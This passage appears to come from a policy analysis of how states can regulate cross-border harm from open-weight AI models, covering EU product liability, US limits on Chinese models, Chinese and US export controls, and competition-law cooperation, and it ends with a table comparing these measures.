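The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. Older products remain under a directive from 1985. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

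The directive also deals with manufacturers outside the EU, by making other businesses liable in turn:

1. The manufacturer of the product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable as well.
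3. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, the company that stores, packs or dispatches the product is liable.
4. If the victim cannot identify any of these in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one within a month of the victim's request. Some online marketplaces are liable on similar terms.

Suppose State E is in the EU, a company in State C builds the fine-tune into an exercise app for people with back pain, and a firm in State E imports the app. If the app's advice injures a user, the user can sue the importer at home, without having to serve papers or collect money in State C. The importer can then try to recover its loss from the app's maker.

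The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under its preamble, placing such software in an open repository does not in itself count as supplying the market, so a student who uploads a fine-tune for fun is not liable under the directive. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the person who wrote it is not.

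The lab's position is less certain. A free release can still be commercial, because handing over personal data can count as payment, as it does under the AI Act. Courts have also not yet decided whether weights released without training code are open-source software. The lab could also argue that weights are not a product, because the preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" as information. A regulator would reply that weights are run on a computer rather than read as information.

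The directive would not help the 2,000 victims of the fraud. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not money that a fraudster persuades people to send. The victims would have to rely on national law to recover that money. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make some claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

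### Limits on who may use a model

A state can also decide which models its own offices and essential services may run. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the committees' twelve recommendations, including that Congress bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and that companies have an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product.

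The two chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Any ban would depend on the bill of materials, because buyers cannot avoid a model unless they know which products contain it.

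The recommendations bind nobody, but Congress is considering similar rules. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals:

- The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", and software built on those models.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Defense Department to stop using models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. It would also cover derivatives that others make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging those models, or by training a new model on their output.

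Neither was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October, and no general ban covered commercial use. The clause on derivatives would be hard to enforce because a wide search for a model's descendants produces many false matches.

Limits on use protect buyers from models that leak data or hide a flaw, but they do not protect anybody from an attacker who uses the same model. The chairmen cite South Korea, where several large banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October. According to the public reports they rely on, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning Korean banks from using DeepSeek would not have prevented the breaches, because the attacker was the one using the model. Similarly, if State E had banned the lab's model from its ministries, the operator could still have defrauded all 2,000 victims.

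A trade restriction on the developer has a similar gap. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies but does not prevent Americans from downloading what Zhipu publishes. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American standards agency has found one of Zhipu's models to be the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks.

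### China's proposed export controls

Normally, only the developer's home state can compel the developer to act before the weights are public. China and the United States have both recently tried to control the export of AI models, but in different ways.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to restrict or prohibit the export of 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models and agents. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the prohibited technologies include AI-driven generation of malicious code and the restricted ones include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Models with more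 than 2 trillion parameters would also be restricted, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

The controls would affect each way of supplying a model differently:

| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| The company installs it on a customer's servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
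| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence possible |
| The company publishes the weights | An export, with an automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said that open-source exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them. The proposal would therefore give the Chinese government notice of a release but would not ordinarily delay it. Developers could still lose this treatment. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

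The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not published a final list by early December. In the meantime, exporters must register before transferring a listed technology to a foreign owner or licensing it for use abroad. MOFCOM asks for the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. These questions suit a contract with one customer much better than an upload that anyone may download.

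DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, completed registrations in late October. MiniMax's covers both the open release and the overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). An entrepreneur told the news agency that smaller companies had previously held back abroad because they had to judge the legal limits for themselves. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so its registration did not open a new market.

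If State A had such a system, it could ask the lab for test results before granting the licence, but it might not do so to protect people in State E. China's ministry justifies its controls mainly by threats to national security. It also mentions the common security of mankind, but ordinary fraud abroad is not among its concerns.

### American export rules and the June 2026 order

American export controls do not apply to published technology or software, meaning material that the public can obtain and is free to pass on. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not published weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the department announced plans to rescind it.

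The department's order to Anthropic is a different case because nobody had published the models' weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the department told the company it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It could not have withdrawn published weights this way. Anthropic has since publicly released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

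The order treated access to a hosted model as an export, whereas China's proposal expressly does not. Neither country's rules do much to stop a developer from publishing weights. To require a licence before publication, the US government would have to change the exclusion, and would then face the argument that publishing weights is speech.

The June order also gave other countries a reason to value open models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) observes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. It recommends that smaller states keep open-weight models available as one of several safeguards against such a cutoff, because no government can switch off a copy that a country already has. State E may therefore be reluctant to ask State A for stricter control over releases, even though its residents have lost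 money to a fine-tuned model.

### How competition authorities began to cooperate

The disputes over shipping, watches and uranium eventually led governments to negotiate. The United States made agreements on competition cases with West Germany in 1976, Australia in 1982 and Canada in 1984, mainly about notifying and consulting each other.

The 1991 agreement between the United States and the European Commission went further. Under it, each side is to consider the other's important interests before acting. Either authority may also ask the other to act, which lawyers call "positive comity". If conduct in Europe harms important American interests, for example, the Americans may ask the Commission to proceed against it under European law. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's approval in 1994 because the Commission had lacked the power to conclude the agreement, and the Council of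 the EU approved it the following year.

A second agreement, in 1998, dealt with the risk that both sides would pursue the same case. The authority that makes a request normally suspends its own proceedings if the conduct takes place mainly in the other's territory and is aimed mainly at people there. In return, the other authority must investigate properly and try to obtain a remedy or open proceedings within about six months. The agreement does not cover mergers.

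The best-known request came from the U.S. Department of Justice in 1997. Sabre, an American airline booking system, complained that Air France and other owners of its European competitor Amadeus were giving it worse flight information than they gave Amadeus. The Commission brought formal objections against Air France in 1999 and closed the case in 2000, after the airline agreed to treat Sabre equally. Authorities have seldom made formal requests since then. They mostly cooperate through informal contact between the officials on a case.

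Cartel cases provided a stronger reason to cooperate. Since 1993 the United States has automatically granted immunity to the first company that reports a cartel before an investigation has begun, if it meets certain conditions. The Commission introduced a leniency programme in 1996 and has offered full immunity to the first company since 2002. A cartel member that confesses in only one place risks fines elsewhere. Companies therefore apply to several authorities at about the same time, and often let them discuss the evidence with each other. In May 2007, American, British and EU officials carried out coordinated raids on the makers of marine hose, in the case that later led to Pisciotti's arrest.

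### What would have to match for AI

Under the 1991 agreement, one authority can ask another to apply the other's own law, so that law has to prohibit the conduct. State E could ask State D to prosecute the operator, because both countries very probably forbid fraud. But it could not usefully ask State A to act against the lab for skipping a test that State A does not require.

State A's authority would also need power to act for people who live in other countries. Competition law is a poor model because competition authorities generally protect their own countries' markets, and the United States exempts some export cartels from its antitrust law. A testing duty would help State E only if the developer had to consider harm in any country, and if the duty could be breached even when all the victims were foreign.

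The two authorities would then have to exchange evidence. The 1991 agreement does not let them share confidential business information without the company's consent, although a 2013 agreement between the EU and Switzerland allows this under certain conditions. Sharing AI test results would be harder, because they may reveal trade secrets and show an attacker what the model is good at.

Leniency is probably the hardest part to copy. Cartel members have a reason to confess quickly because another member could confess first. A lab that skipped its tests has no accomplice at another company, so it lacks that incentive. Authorities could instead offer lower penalties to developers who quickly report a dangerous model or a serious incident, and agree to honour each other's offers. Without such an agreement, a developer that reported a problem in State A would be providing State E with evidence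 against itself.

Governments have begun to cooperate on testing, which needs less agreement on law. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, a British and an American government institute published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working exploits for recent software flaws, against 24% for the best earlier open model. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

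Britain and the United States thus had four days' warning before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, but they had no power over the company, and only China could have delayed the release. Four days is enough time to alert banks and hospitals but not to repair their systems.

China and the United States also set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, along with a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. They have also agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A similar incident channel between State E and State A could help State E's regulator, because the lab's own government could then ask the lab what happened. It would not oblige either government to test a model before release.

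Other talks include more countries but have less specific aims. The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, starting in Geneva in 2026. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China's commerce ministry has promised to ease exports for joint work among the members. That would help Chinese technology spread, but it gives members no way to ask China to act against a Chinese developer.

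### Comparing the measures

While the fraud in State E is still going on, State E's regulator should first write to the cloud company and the police in State D, because they may be able to stop the operator. Banks can help the victims in the meantime. The other measures mostly protect against later harm. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who it reaches | How fast | What escapes |
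|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to a repository | The host, and people who would have downloaded the file there | Days | Mirrors, BitTorrent and existing copies |
| Host blocks the country | Casual users in State E | Hours, once the host decides | VPN users, and everyone abroad, including the operator |
| Request to a cloud company | The operator, if it rents machines there | Days or weeks | Operators with their own machines or an uncooperative provider |
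| Bank refunds | Victims | Days or weeks, once the rule exists | Payments sent abroad, and any harm other than lost money |
| Product liability | Importers and other businesses in the EU | Years | Lost money, and non-commercial open-source software |
| Limits on official use | Public bodies and their suppliers | Months or years | Private users and criminals |
| Home-state licence | The developer | Before release | Models already public, and releases that get an automatic licence |
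| Request to another authority | The operator, and the lab only if State A has a matching rule | Months or years | Anything the other state permits |
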